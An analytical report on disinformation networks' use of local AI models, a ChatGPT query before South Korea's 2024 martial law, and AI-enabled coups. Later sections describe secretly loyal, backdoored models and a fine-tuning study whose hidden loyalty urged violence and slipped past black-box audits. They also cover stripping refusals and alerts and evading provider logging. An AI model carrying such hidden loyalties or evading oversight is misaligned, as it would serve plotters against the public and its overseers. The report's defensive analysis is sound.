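The login page is better evidence, though still moderate. In March 2025, a web address belonging to a site called DarkPulsar showed the login screen of Open WebUI, a program that provides a chat window for models people host themselves. Recorded Future is almost certain that DarkPulsar is one of Dougan's personal projects and that it shares a server in Russia with known CopyCop sites. So someone close to the network had probably set up a private chatbot. However, Open WebUI can also pass requests to a commercial service, and nobody outside could see past the login screen.

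Dougan gave stronger evidence in a French television interview in June 2025. Frames from the broadcast show a Python script with a function called "restart_ollama". Ollama is the program that the Chinese surveillance tool in OpenAI's 2025 report used to run a small Llama model. People restart software that they run themselves, so the function's name is a good sign that Dougan had a local model working. But he chose what to show the camera, the script could have belonged to a different project, and the frames do not link it to any particular article.

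Dougan's own statements are the most direct public evidence of local deployment. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news, and said that new ones should learn from a Russian perspective. He mentioned an uncensored version of Meta's Llama and said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles with which to fine-tune Western models. In the French interview, he claimed to use his own models rather than a commercial API. He is hardly a reliable witness, and he had reason to make his project sound impressive because he was asking a state agency for help. But his claims fit the script and the login page, and he gave a believable motive, that Western models would not write what he wanted. I consider his statements good evidence of local deployment but poor evidence of how well it worked.

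The Treasury's finding about the GRU-funded server is the strongest evidence because it comes from a government with its own intelligence sources and does not depend on what Dougan chose to reveal. However, outsiders cannot inspect that intelligence. The Washington Post also reported the self-hosted Llama models, and Recorded Future presents its own discoveries as corroboration. Together, these sources make it very likely that CopyCop ran local models by early 2025, though leftover text alone would not have established this.

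### Which version of Llama?

Recorded Future's identification of the exact model is less certain and contains a mistake. In its key findings, it names Llama-3-8b, a model with eight billion weights, but later it names Llama-3.1-8b and gives its cutoff as March 2023. Meta's model cards list that date for the eight-billion version of Llama 3, and December 2023 for every size of Llama 3.1. The two uncensored variants that Recorded Future considers most likely also have "Llama 3" in their names, so "3.1" is probably an error.

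With that correction the identification is consistent, but the evidence for it is still weak. The model's stated cutoff differed from Meta's date by two months, and Recorded Future chose its two candidates because they were the most popular uncensored versions. Dougan may just as well have used a less popular one, or a version he had fine-tuned himself. Still, CopyCop probably used something from the Llama 3 family.

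Meta could not see any of this. A model of that size runs on one good graphics card, and the operators would not have needed to download anything from Meta, because other people had made and uploaded the uncensored variants.

### Thirty-five websites and the warning they gave

CopyCop's operators register websites in batches and leave many of them idle for months, which gives investigators a chance to find a site before it carries a false story. They registered 35 American-themed sites on January 29, 2025, and Recorded Future identified them in April. Finding one site can also lead investigators to others on the same server. Recorded Future was almost certain that all 35 were on a single rented server, although most were behind Cloudflare, a service that conceals where a website is hosted.

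By September, when Recorded Future published its findings, only six of the 35 had carried an original false story or appeared on social media. The other 29 were still rewriting ordinary news, so the operators had not put them to serious use in the more than four months that investigators had known about them.

The amount of warning varied among the six. Capital City Daily posted a video in April in which a supposed member of a Mexican cartel claimed that Ukraine was selling American weapons to the cartel, so Recorded Future may have found the site too late to warn of it. Silver City News and WVAL News published the story about the coming Russian attack in June, at least a month after Recorded Future had identified both sites.

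Readers of Silver City News didn't benefit from that month. Most of the new sites went unreported until Recorded Future published its list in September, about three months after the story ran. A company may tell its paying customers earlier, but a voter or a local journalist would not have known about the sites.

The warning was also vague. The sites' names showed which country and what kind of reader the operators were targeting, but not which stories the sites would run or when. In January 2025, the next national election in the United States was 21 months away. The 120 sites registered in May 2024 were more informative, because the operators registered them less than six months before a presidential election and Recorded Future had found them by early June.

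None of this depends on which AI model the operators used, or whether they used one. Someone has to register a domain and pay for hosting even if every article is produced on the operators' own computers.

### Armenia's election in June 2026

Armenia, which had been moving away from Russia and towards Europe, held a parliamentary election on June 7, 2026. *All operations on Armenia* (Bodnar and N., 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found that Storm-1516 had targeted Armenia more than any other country in the year to April. The study recorded over 30 campaigns, most of them against Pashinyan. The accusations against him included running brothels and buying mansions abroad. About a dozen of the false claims started on CopyCop sites. In one case the operators built a website for a fake Armenian activist group so that it could denounce a report by their own fake French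 newspaper.

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) later examined 45 campaigns. Its *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) reports that posts from just 15 of them had collected 149.5 million views on X. Since 91% of the posts were in English, most of the viewers were probably not Armenian voters. The operators also tried to reach voters in their own language. Before Hungary's election, they had begun buying Facebook ads that led to fake Hungarian-language sites, and they followed a similar pattern in Armenia, according to Gnida Project's *Disinformation update*. CheckFirst's *Noise Without Effect* (2026) counts 56 Storm-1516 sites aimed at Armenians. A fact-checker at the Armenian outlet CivilNet told the Taipei Times (2026) that some Armenian outlets repeated fake stories because they took the source for a real news organisation.

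To connect the websites to one another, DFRLab gives most weight to things an operator has to choose, such as a shared email address, author account or visitor-tracking code. Shared servers, page designs and images count for less. Sharing a popular hosting company counts for almost nothing, because thousands of unrelated sites use it. In a sample of twelve sites, DFRLab found no shared tracking codes, which suggests that the operators took some care. It still connected ten of them through overlapping evidence, including a common design theme and nearly identical page structures. DFRLab cautions that this evidence points to a common origin but does not by itself identify the operator.

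Two of the ten, Armenia Daily and Daily Armenia, used web addresses that once belonged to an Armenian news company and a travel company. New owners registered the addresses through an intermediary in October and November 2025, at least six months before the election. The change of ownership was a usable early signal, but DFRLab published its analysis in late July, after the election.

Articles on these sites also contained traces of machine writing. The Armenian was fluent, but the Russian words for "stated" and "allegedly" appeared mid-sentence, and a few words combined a Russian stem in Cyrillic letters with a correct Armenian ending. DFRLab found nothing similar on the mainstream Armenian sites it checked. It suspects that an automated system produced the articles from Russian text but has not confirmed this. One article contained a few Chinese characters. Chinese open-weight models sometimes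 insert Chinese into text in other languages, so the network may have switched from Llama to one of them, but the characters are not enough evidence to tell.

CopyCop continued after the vote. Between June 24 and July 13, it impersonated media outlets three times in a campaign against an American-backed AI data centre in Armenia, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* (2026). One fake announcement, supposedly from the Iranian military, called the building a legitimate target.

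### The American midterms of November 2026

The network's most visible work in the United States in 2026 was video. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes one attack. On Tuesday, October 20, an X account created the month before posted two fake videos making accusations against a Democratic Senate candidate. Fifteen accounts that Clemson's Darren Linvill considers bots shared the post at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos in new posts, and it had roughly 857,000 views within a day. By late Wednesday, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large accounts, and the other two had deleted their posts.

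YAC News reports that the targets that October included three Democratic candidates, in Texas, Ohio and Maine. For the Ohio and Maine candidates, the operators used synthetic voices to dub new words over real local news broadcasts.

Researchers attributed the videos to Storm-1516 mainly by its habits. Linvill cites its use of real actors with AI-swapped faces, and the large accounts had spread its stories before. This method works whichever AI tools the operators use, but only once a video is online. The attack NPR described did not need a fake newspaper, so monitoring newly registered websites would have given no warning. The new X account had existed for weeks, but it had few followers and little to distinguish it, so only X could have noticed it.

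### Rybar's plans, as OpenAI saw them

OpenAI has the kind of information about Rybar, another Russian network, that investigators lack about CopyCop. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI calls the activity "Fish Food" because several linked ChatGPT accounts were feeding text both to Rybar's own channels and to accounts with no declared connection to it.

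In one case, a user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account, so they would have looked to readers like the work of six people who happened to agree. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

The same user wanted help with business plans. ChatGPT translated a list of services Rybar could sell, including networks of accounts, paid articles in French-language media and an "investigative journalism" website about Africa. It also edited a proposal that included an election-interference team, which would recruit local agents and organise large events. The user also asked about the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon, and sketched a campaign in Madagascar that might involve inflaming protests. The most ambitious project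 had a budget of up to $600,000 a year.

A plan like that is a much better warning than a new website, because it names a country and describes what the operators want to do there. But OpenAI could not find any activity on the ground in Africa that matched the pitches. It also did not know whether a client had bought anything, or how the comments got from ChatGPT to the accounts that posted them. Some of those accounts also posted material that OpenAI's models had not written.

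If Rybar had used a local model, it would have kept the African plans and the budget to itself. Investigators would still have had its public channels, and they could have found some of its hidden connections. DFRLab, for example, had already linked Rybar to REST Media, an anonymous website presented as an analysis portal. REST Media relied on Storm-1516's distribution network for a long time before announcing its closure in March 2026, according to another update from Gnida Project (2026).

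Investigators can see what CopyCop publishes, and often where and when it sets up a site, but not what the GRU asked for, how many people do the work or which story comes next. If Dougan had sent his articles through OpenAI's API, the company would have received a steady stream of automated requests to rewrite the news, and could have matched its models' output to the websites. It might still have missed the forgeries, since people seem to have prepared those separately. Leaks sometimes reveal part of what investigators can't see. In May 2026 Gnida Project wrote that documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian propaganda contractor, pointed to coordination between Storm-1516 and Russia's Presidential Administration.

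### Who was still watching in 2026

By 2026, the US government was collecting less of this outside evidence in public. Four days before the 2024 presidential election, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly attributed a fake video to Russian influence actors (Michigan Public, 2024). Researchers had already said that the video matched Storm-1516's work.

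Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation that April. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem significantly cut CISA's work on election disinformation, according to a Euromaidan Press summary of an article in the technology news site *The Register*. State election officials therefore prepared for the midterms with less federal help.

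The intelligence agencies were still monitoring foreign election meddling in October 2026, when the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees said they had seen a recent classified report on it. But NPR's account of the fake Senate videos relies on university and private researchers to identify who made them, and quotes no public finding from the agencies.

European governments remained more open about it. VIGINUM had published a count of 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025, and Britain sanctioned CGE at the end of 2025. In January 2026, Armenia's foreign intelligence service warned that influence operations would probably grow before the election.

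X suspended accounts in the October case, but only after the video had spread. Meta was also still investigating, and it gave OpenAI the lead that exposed a different Russian operation, which was placing articles in African newspapers. Meta removed the Facebook pages involved. But in August 2024 it had shut down CrowdTangle, a tool outside researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

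Private companies and research groups did most of the public analysis. Clemson, Graphika and Alethea analysed the fake Senate videos within days. ISD, CheckFirst, Recorded Future and Gnida Project published on Armenia during 2026. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, counted 31 false pro-Kremlin reports about the Armenian campaign in a single week, according to *Armenian election campaign features rampant Russian disinformation* (2026). Stanford's Internet Observatory had helped lead a large monitoring project for the American elections of 2020 and 2022, but did not continue it in 2024. DFRLab was still tracking Storm-1516 in September 2026, when it published an investigation of an operation against the Baltic states.

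## South Korea's 2024 martial law and the ChatGPT query reported two hours before it

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens took to the streets in protest, as Rising and Kim (2024) describe in *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*. Lawmakers got into the building and voted 190–0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

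Investigators later said that one of Yoon's senior bodyguards had asked ChatGPT about martial law two hours before the announcement. If they are right, a sign of an attempted seizure of power reached OpenAI's servers before the public knew about it. The query would have been nearly useless as a warning, and its value as evidence is still disputed.

### What Lee Kwang-woo is supposed to have asked

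Lee Kwang-woo was head of the bodyguard division of the Presidential Security Service (PSS). Gizmodo's *Investigators Say South Korean President's Bodyguard Asked ChatGPT About 'Martial Law'* puts the query at 8:30 p.m., citing the Korean newspaper *The Hankyoreh*. Yoon declared martial law at 10:23 p.m., which would be 1 hour and 53 minutes later.

Gizmodo gives two versions of what Lee typed. In one, he asked about "martial law," "declaration of martial law," and "dissolution of the National Assembly." In the other, he asked what would happen if Yoon declared martial law. A law student might type the same three terms. A question about Yoon would be only slightly more suspicious, because people also speculate about presidents they dislike.

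Investigators found the query while investigating how the PSS had stopped them from arresting Yoon in January 2025. According to The Korea Times' *Court reviews arrest warrants for 2 presidential security officials* (2025), they accused Lee and the acting PSS chief, Kim Seong-hoon, of obstruction and of telling subordinates to delete records of Yoon's phone calls with military commanders. The Asia Business Daily's *Police Secure Secret Phones of Security Chief and Security Headquarters Director* reports that police had obtained both men's encrypted work phones that February.

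Gizmodo attributes the discovery to digital forensics, so investigators probably recovered the query from one of Lee's devices and didn't get it from OpenAI. The public accounts don't identify the device. An ordinary phone or computer seems more likely than the encrypted phone because, according to The Asia Business Daily, Kim told reporters that the encrypted phones delete their data every two days.

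Lee's lawyer did not deny that Lee had asked ChatGPT about martial law, but said the investigators had the time wrong and that Lee had asked after the declaration. The question was normal by then, as "martial law" became the most-searched term on Google in South Korea, with more than two million searches in 24 hours (The Korea Times, 2024). OpenAI's record of when the prompt arrived could have settled the dispute, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone asked for it.

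Even if Lee asked ChatGPT about martial law at 8:30, the query would be poor evidence that he helped plan it. Yoon had already met the police chiefs that evening and begun phoning ministers, so Lee, as head of his bodyguards, could easily have overheard something and wondered what it meant. If Lee had spent months preparing for martial law, he would have had less need to ask a chatbot about it.

No court seems to have resolved the question. In March 2025 a judge refused to issue arrest warrants for Lee and Kim. The Korean legal newspaper 한국법률일보 quotes him as saying that the charges were open to dispute and that he saw too little risk that the men would flee or destroy evidence. In July 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Lee to two and a half years in prison for blocking Yoon's arrest. Choi's *'Blocking the Arrest of Yoon Suk-yeol'* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning without mentioning ChatGPT.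 The crime took place a month after martial law, so the judges probably didn't need to decide what Lee knew on December 3.

### The earlier signs

Investigators have since found many earlier signs. Special counsel Cho Eun-suk, an independent prosecutor, concluded in December 2025 that Yoon had been preparing for martial law since at least October 2023, according to *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law* (Yoon Min-sik, 2025). The Korea Times' *How Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law unfolded* reconstructs the final months from the indictment and investigators' records.

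| Sign | Lead time | Who could see it then |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon begins preparing, by October 2023 | About 14 months | Yoon and a few allies |
| Yoon tells security chiefs that emergency powers are the only way forward, spring 2024 | About 8 months | The officials in the room |
| Yoon's former security chief, Kim Yong-hyun, becomes defence minister, September 6 | 88 days | Everyone |
| The military flies drones to Pyongyang to provoke North Korea, October | About 2 months | The military and North Korea, which complained publicly |
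| Kim Yong-hyun starts drafting the declaration and decrees, November 24 | 9 days | Kim and, later, Yoon |
| A former intelligence commander prepares to seize the election commission, from November 30 | 3 days | Kim and some intelligence officers |
| Yoon and Kim give two police chiefs orders to blockade the Assembly, about 7 p.m. on December 3 | About 3 hours | The two chiefs |
| Yoon starts phoning ministers, 8 p.m. | 2 hours 23 minutes | The ministers |
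| Lee asks ChatGPT about martial law, 8:30 p.m. (disputed) | 1 hour 53 minutes | Lee and, in principle, OpenAI |

The public could see only the appointment and North Korea's complaint about the drones. In August and September 2024, politicians in the opposition Democratic Party correctly took the appointment as a sign that the government was preparing for martial law, and said so publicly. The presidential office dismissed the idea. The politicians' warning came about three months ahead and named the right man, which made it much better than anything OpenAI could have got from Lee's query. But opposition parties make many accusations against governments, and voters had no access to the private meetings that would have supported this one.

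Prosecutors learned about those meetings only afterwards, and the account is still changing. In May 2026 a second special prosecutor's team said the military's counterintelligence command had been preparing for martial law since the first half of 2024, according to Financial News' *Special Prosecutor Team Says DCC Has Been Preparing for Martial Law* (2026). In September a former defence minister, Shin Won-sik, corrected his testimony about Yoon's earlier remarks on the military's role. He attributed his first interpretation to trauma from the 1979 coup, according to Financial News' *Shin Won-sik Says Yoon's Remarks on the Military's Role* (2026).

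The courts have nonetheless accepted the main accusation. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection and Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years. Yoon's appeal was still in progress in September. The former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, got 23 years at his first trial, though prosecutors had asked for 15 (JURIST, *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years*). In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for Yoon, in the first of his cases to reach it (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). On December 4 an appeals court cut Yoon's sentence for the drone operation from 30 years to 23 (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). The court still called the plan to provoke North Korea highly reprehensible (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over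 NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

Few people seem to have known the date in advance. General Park An-su, whom Yoon put in charge of martial law, said he learned of it from the televised announcement (The Korea Times' *Martial law commander unaware of situation until Yoon's public announcement* (2024)). Park had an incentive to say this whether or not it was true. The national police chief also told lawmakers that he had heard about it from the news (The Korea Times, 2024), but he turned out to have met Yoon that evening. Still, Yoon told his ministers that even his wife and chief of staff did not know. Only a small number of people could therefore have typed a revealing question into ChatGPT.

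### How many alerts would have been true?

Suppose OpenAI had set up a system to catch queries like Lee's. It would have difficulty distinguishing them from the questions that students, journalists and novelists ask about martial law. The numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works.

In a hypothetical case, 20,000 people in South Korea ask ChatGPT about declaring martial law in the week before it happens, and 10 of them are insiders who know about the plan. If OpenAI raises an alert for all 20,000, 1 alert in 2,000 identifies an insider.

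A classifier could narrow this down. Let *I* be the number of insiders who ask and *N* the number of other people who ask. If the classifier flags a share *s* of the insiders and a share *f* of the others, then:

share of alerts that are true = *sI* / (*sI* + *fN*)

If the classifier catches 80% of the insiders and wrongly flags 2% of the others, OpenAI gets 8 true alerts and about 400 false ones, so about 2% of the alerts are true. These rates are optimistic, because the classifier would have little information to distinguish an insider from a student who typed the same three terms.

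Knowing who the users are would help much more. If OpenAI had verified which accounts belong to staff of the presidential office, the PSS and the military commands, it could examine only those accounts. This example assumes that 100 of the 20,000 people work there, including all 10 insiders. Officials sometimes have legitimate reasons to ask detailed questions about emergency powers, so it also assumes that the classifier wrongly flags 20% of the innocent ones. The classifier would then produce 8 true alerts and 18 false ones, so 31% of alerts would be true, about fifteen times the share without verified identities.

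This holds only in the week before a coup. South Korea had gone some 40 years, or roughly 2,080 weeks, without martial law. At 18 false alerts a week, OpenAI would have investigated more than 37,000 innocent queries from officials over that period to find 8 true alerts, or about 1 in 4,700. Watching for a sudden rise in the weekly total would also produce false alarms. The 8 true alerts would raise the total from 18 to 26, but if false alerts arrive independently, a rise that large happens by chance two or three times a year.

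The identities would also be hard to get, because an official with a guilty conscience can use a personal account.

A more specific prompt would change the calculation. Kim Yong-hyun spent the last nine days before martial law drafting decrees, though there is no sign that he used AI to do it. If he had asked ChatGPT to polish an order that banned all political activity and named real commanders, very few innocent users would have sent anything similar. *N* would have been close to zero, and a single alert would have been enough to justify a phone call.

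### Whom could OpenAI have called?

At 8:30 p.m. in Seoul, it was 3:30 a.m. in San Francisco. Someone at OpenAI would have had less than two hours to read the query, find out who Lee was, decide that it mattered and choose whom to tell.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it may refer a user to law enforcement when its reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Lee's three terms contained no threat, so the company would have had to decide for itself whether to report him. Referring serious cases to the police works well when a user is planning a shooting, but it assumes that the police are not involved in what the user is planning.

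Yoon met the national and city police chiefs at a safe house about three hours before he declared martial law, according to The Korea Times (2025). A call to either chief's office might have told the plotters that someone had noticed. Michigan Public's *In South Korea, insurrection charges are closing in on the president* (2024) reports that police investigators arrested both chiefs eight days after the declaration. So there were honest officers in the force, but a company in California could not have known which ones they were.

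The other obvious contacts were no safer. The PSS employed Lee. The head of the National Intelligence Service had attended the spring meeting at which Yoon talked about emergency powers, and the special counsel's team arrested him in November 2025 (Ji's *Martial law probe arrests South Korean ex-spy chief Cho, ex-PM Hwang* (2025)). The chief of military counterintelligence was one of Yoon's closest allies in the plan. The interior minister later received a seven-year sentence for passing on Yoon's orders to cut power and water to critical media outlets, according to JURIST's *South Korea court sentences former minister to prison*.

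The speaker of the National Assembly would have been the best person for OpenAI to call, because the Assembly had the power to end martial law and, with two hours' notice, lawmakers could have entered the building before the police closed it off. But OpenAI would have been giving a government employee's private chat to the president's political opponents over what was almost certain to be a false alarm. If it did this every time an official asked about martial law, it would do a lot of damage and people would soon ignore its warnings.

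With stronger evidence, such as a draft decree, the call would be worth making. A developer could agree in advance on contacts outside the executive branch, perhaps in the legislature or the courts. It would need contacts for many countries and would have to keep checking that they were independent. It would also need a high threshold for reporting, since a false report of a coup could cause a crisis. Publishing the evidence would avoid having to choose a contact, but OpenAI took about four months to publish the plan against Sanae Takaichi, and in South Korea a developer would have had less than two hours before martial law was declared.

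### If Lee had used a local model

If the query had gone to a local model instead of ChatGPT, OpenAI would have lost almost no usable warning. There is no sign that the company noticed the query at the time, and it had no good reason to.

The loss of later evidence could have been greater. According to an opinion piece on the Korean news site Newspim, *'AI 특권' 어디까지 허용할 수 있을까?* (정, 2026), Korean investigators have begun to open a suspect's ChatGPT app before their text messages because people are franker with a chatbot. If a suspect uses only a local model, investigators have no such app to check, but the model may still leave traces on the device.

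Forensic researchers are studying how to recover evidence of AI use from both remote and local models. *Conversational AI forensics* (Cho, Park and colleagues) covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, while *LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025) examines applications that run models locally. *Comparative Analysis and Utilization of Digital Forensic Artifacts* compares the two kinds of evidence on Windows computers. Its scripts automatically extract traces from a copy of the disk, and in staged scenarios the method was effective for tracking what a user had done. Where the traces are stored and how long they last depend on whether the model runs locally or on a remote server.

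The police apparently got Lee's query from a device, so they might have found it even if he had used a local model. But there would have been no chance of a second copy on OpenAI's servers, with a timestamp that neither Lee nor the investigators could have altered. That timestamp might have settled whether he asked at 8:30 or after the declaration.

They would also have depended on Lee not to wipe the device, and his colleagues' behaviour gives little reason for confidence that he wouldn't have. Financial News' *'Martial Law State Council' CCTV Secured* (2025) reports that police found traces of remote deletion on the server for the encrypted phones. Prosecutors charged Kim Seong-hoon with ordering the deletion of three commanders' call logs.

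## Coups staged with AI in place of human supporters

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol needed generals, police chiefs and soldiers to impose martial law, and some of the people around him later gave evidence about what he had said. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider what happens when a leader can give that work to AI. A plot with fewer people has fewer witnesses, so records of AI use become a larger share of the evidence. If the AI runs on the plotters' own hardware, they hold those records rather than the developer.

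Davidson and colleagues are describing AI that would outperform top human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons development, and could control robots that replace soldiers. They say the AI of April 2025 was far from this. Much less advanced AI could draft decrees and sort personnel files, so some of their argument applies sooner.

### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

An AI system has a singular loyalty if it openly obeys an institution's leader above everything else. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival power is arming. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. The robots may then obey an illegal order.

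An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. Unlike a backdoor that reacts to a fixed phrase, it would pursue that person's interests even in situations nobody had planned for. Davidson and colleagues worry most about executives at AI companies. Once AI does most of a company's research, the chief executive could have the current models build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after. An army might eventually buy a descendant of those models.

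Exclusive access means a few people control abilities nobody else has, such as hacking into most of an army's drones at once. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading AI projects to shrink as costs rise, and fewer people within each project to have access as AI replaces the researchers who now use the best models.

These risks reinforce one another. A chief executive with openly loyal AI staff can use them to create secretly loyal successors, and a president with an exclusive AI adviser can ask it which military systems would obey orders to support a coup. Someone who downloads a model doesn't get exclusive access, since anyone else can download it, but they can fine-tune their copy to be loyal to them, openly or secretly.

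### How refusals and leaks stop coups

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain military coups. Soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so most of them side with whoever they expect to win. The plotters mainly need to convince everyone that everyone else has already accepted the new government, which is why they seize radio stations. Some gather the top generals, announce that all of them have agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

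A small force can therefore be enough. Davidson and colleagues mention that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Davidson thinks an automated army would be similar. A tenth of the systems could win if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

A single refusal is dangerous to coup plotters because it shows everyone that support is not unanimous. One refusal cited in *AI-Enabled Coups* is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but by then the country knew about it.

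The risk of a leak depends even more on how many people know. If everyone who learns of a plot independently has a 2% chance of exposing it in time, and 200 people know, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If AI replaces 190 of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The 2% is invented, and real plotters choose people they trust, who may all keep quiet for the same reasons. Still, reducing the number of people who know would make almost any plot less likely to be exposed.

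Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to fill part of this gap by alerting independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. A closed developer could build such an alert into its service. Someone running a model on their own machine can remove the alert by fine-tuning the model, or stop it from being sent by disconnecting the machine from the internet.

Human cooperation also matters after a coup. Davidson describes military rulers in Ghana who handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with them. Those rulers needed other people to keep the country running, but a ruler with enough capable AI might not. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and economies have reliably served people's interests only because they needed people to take part.

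### A defence minister with a local model

A hypothetical defence minister wants to suspend parliament and has a large open-weight model on the ministry's own servers. The minister fine-tunes the model, uses it to plan and to profile officers, and finally installs it in the army's command software.

A small technical team fine-tunes the model to stop refusing and to treat the minister's orders as valid even when a court has ruled otherwise. If the team had used a closed provider's fine-tuning service, the provider would have received the training examples, and there is some evidence that it could have recognised them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to favour a particular politician. If a user held extreme views that, if acted on, would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to commit violence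 or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 2.5% of similar ones without the trigger.

Lamerton and Roger then asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how concerning samples of the training conversations were. It picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms than at higher concentrations. The minister's examples would be harder to spot, because an assistant that politely defers to a minister is much less alarming than one that encourages terrorism. With a local model, only the technical team would see the data, so outsiders would learn of this step mainly if a team member told them.

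Next the minister has the model draft a decree, a legal justification and a timetable for occupying buildings. A closed provider's log would record all of this with the times, perhaps weeks before the coup. Reviewers could still find it hard to recognise, because some of the work resembles legal activity such as lobbying. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers consider the user's role and duties as well as patterns over many sessions. But a defence minister's duties include planning for emergencies, so only something as specific as a list of opposition lawmakers to detain would stand out.

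Local deployment hinders investigators most during the planning of a coup. In the past, a minister might have needed a lawyer and several staff officers to prepare the planning documents. A minister who works alone with a local model may leave no trace outside their own hardware until they approach their first ally.

The minister chooses allies by having the model read officers' personnel files and estimate who would obey. The provider's log would contain the officers' names and the questions about them. Armies routinely vet officers for disloyalty to the state, so the provider would have to notice that the minister was asking about loyalty to one person. A careful minister could avoid asking this by requesting a neutral summary of each officer and ranking them by hand.

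This step is easier to see from outside. The personnel database may log who opened which files, and a clerk may have to export the files. The minister then has to act on the results by promoting some officers and moving others away from the capital. Other officers would notice, and senior appointments are often public, as Kim Yong-hyun's was in Seoul three months before martial law. But every defence minister transfers officers, so transfers alone are a weak warning sign.

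Finally, the minister installs the model in the software that summarises intelligence for commanders and passes on orders. A coup that used this software wouldn't require robot soldiers. Davidson and colleagues describe plotters who hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses, and have it tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support. The minister could do the same without hacking, having supplied the adviser. The false claim would spread as it would from a captured radio station, except that each officer would hear it from an adviser they trusted.

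If the software sent its requests to a closed provider, the log would contain the standing instructions to put the minister's orders first, and later the false advice. The company could recognise both if its contract let it read military traffic. The instructions would be the useful warning because they could be in the log for months, while the false advice would appear too late. Davidson and colleagues note that reviewing logs afterwards helps only when a plotter needs many bad responses from a model, and in a military system one might be catastrophic.

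Installing a local model still leaves plenty of evidence. Somebody has to pay for the servers, connect the software and test it, and hundreds of officers then use it. All these people would know that the army had a new AI adviser, possibly a year or more before the coup, though they probably wouldn't know whom it was loyal to.

### Which safeguards need the developer?

Forethought's summary, *AI-enabled coups*, divides its proposals into those for AI developers and those for governments. It is also useful to ask which proposals would still work if a minister planning a coup ran a downloaded model on their own hardware.

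| Proposed safeguard | Who has to act | What happens with a local model |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to follow the law and refuse to help with coups | Developer | The minister's team can fine-tune the refusals away |
| Log and review how people use the model | Developer | Only the ministry has the logs |
| Limit government use through contract terms | Developer and government | There may be no contract, only a licence nobody can enforce |
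| Alert outsiders to requests for help with a coup | Developer | The ministry can remove the alert |
| Give legislators, courts and several agencies oversight | Government | Still works if they can inspect the ministry's systems |
| Buy military AI from several suppliers | Government | Still works if the suppliers use different underlying models |
| Stop any one person from controlling too many autonomous weapons | Government | Still works |
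| Audit the systems for hidden loyalties | Independent auditors | Still works if they get the weights and the training data |
| Fit autonomous weapons with an off-switch separate from the AI | Government and manufacturers | Still works |
| Protect whistleblowers | Government | Still works while enough people remain involved |

Local deployment removes the safeguards that operate while someone is using the model. The other safeguards mostly depend on institutions that can resist a minister, and several are harder to apply than they seem.

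Buying from several suppliers is meant to stop one corrupted system from controlling the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that this fails if all the suppliers rely on AI from a single project. Open weights make that mistake easy, since three contractors can each deliver a fine-tuned version of the same free model. To notice this, the purchaser would have to ask what each product is built on. A flaw in the original model would affect all three products, whereas a hidden loyalty that a minister's team added to one version would not spread to the other two.

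An audit also depends heavily on what the auditors can see. Lamerton and Roger tested their models as an outsider would, by talking to them. When the auditors did not know which politician the model favoured, five standard techniques detected nothing, even if the auditors knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. Once they knew the politician, asking the model directly exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts, depending on the model's size. An automated auditor could not reliably tell the altered models from ordinary ones, even when it knew both the politician and the trigger, because ordinary models sometimes gave loyal-looking answers too.

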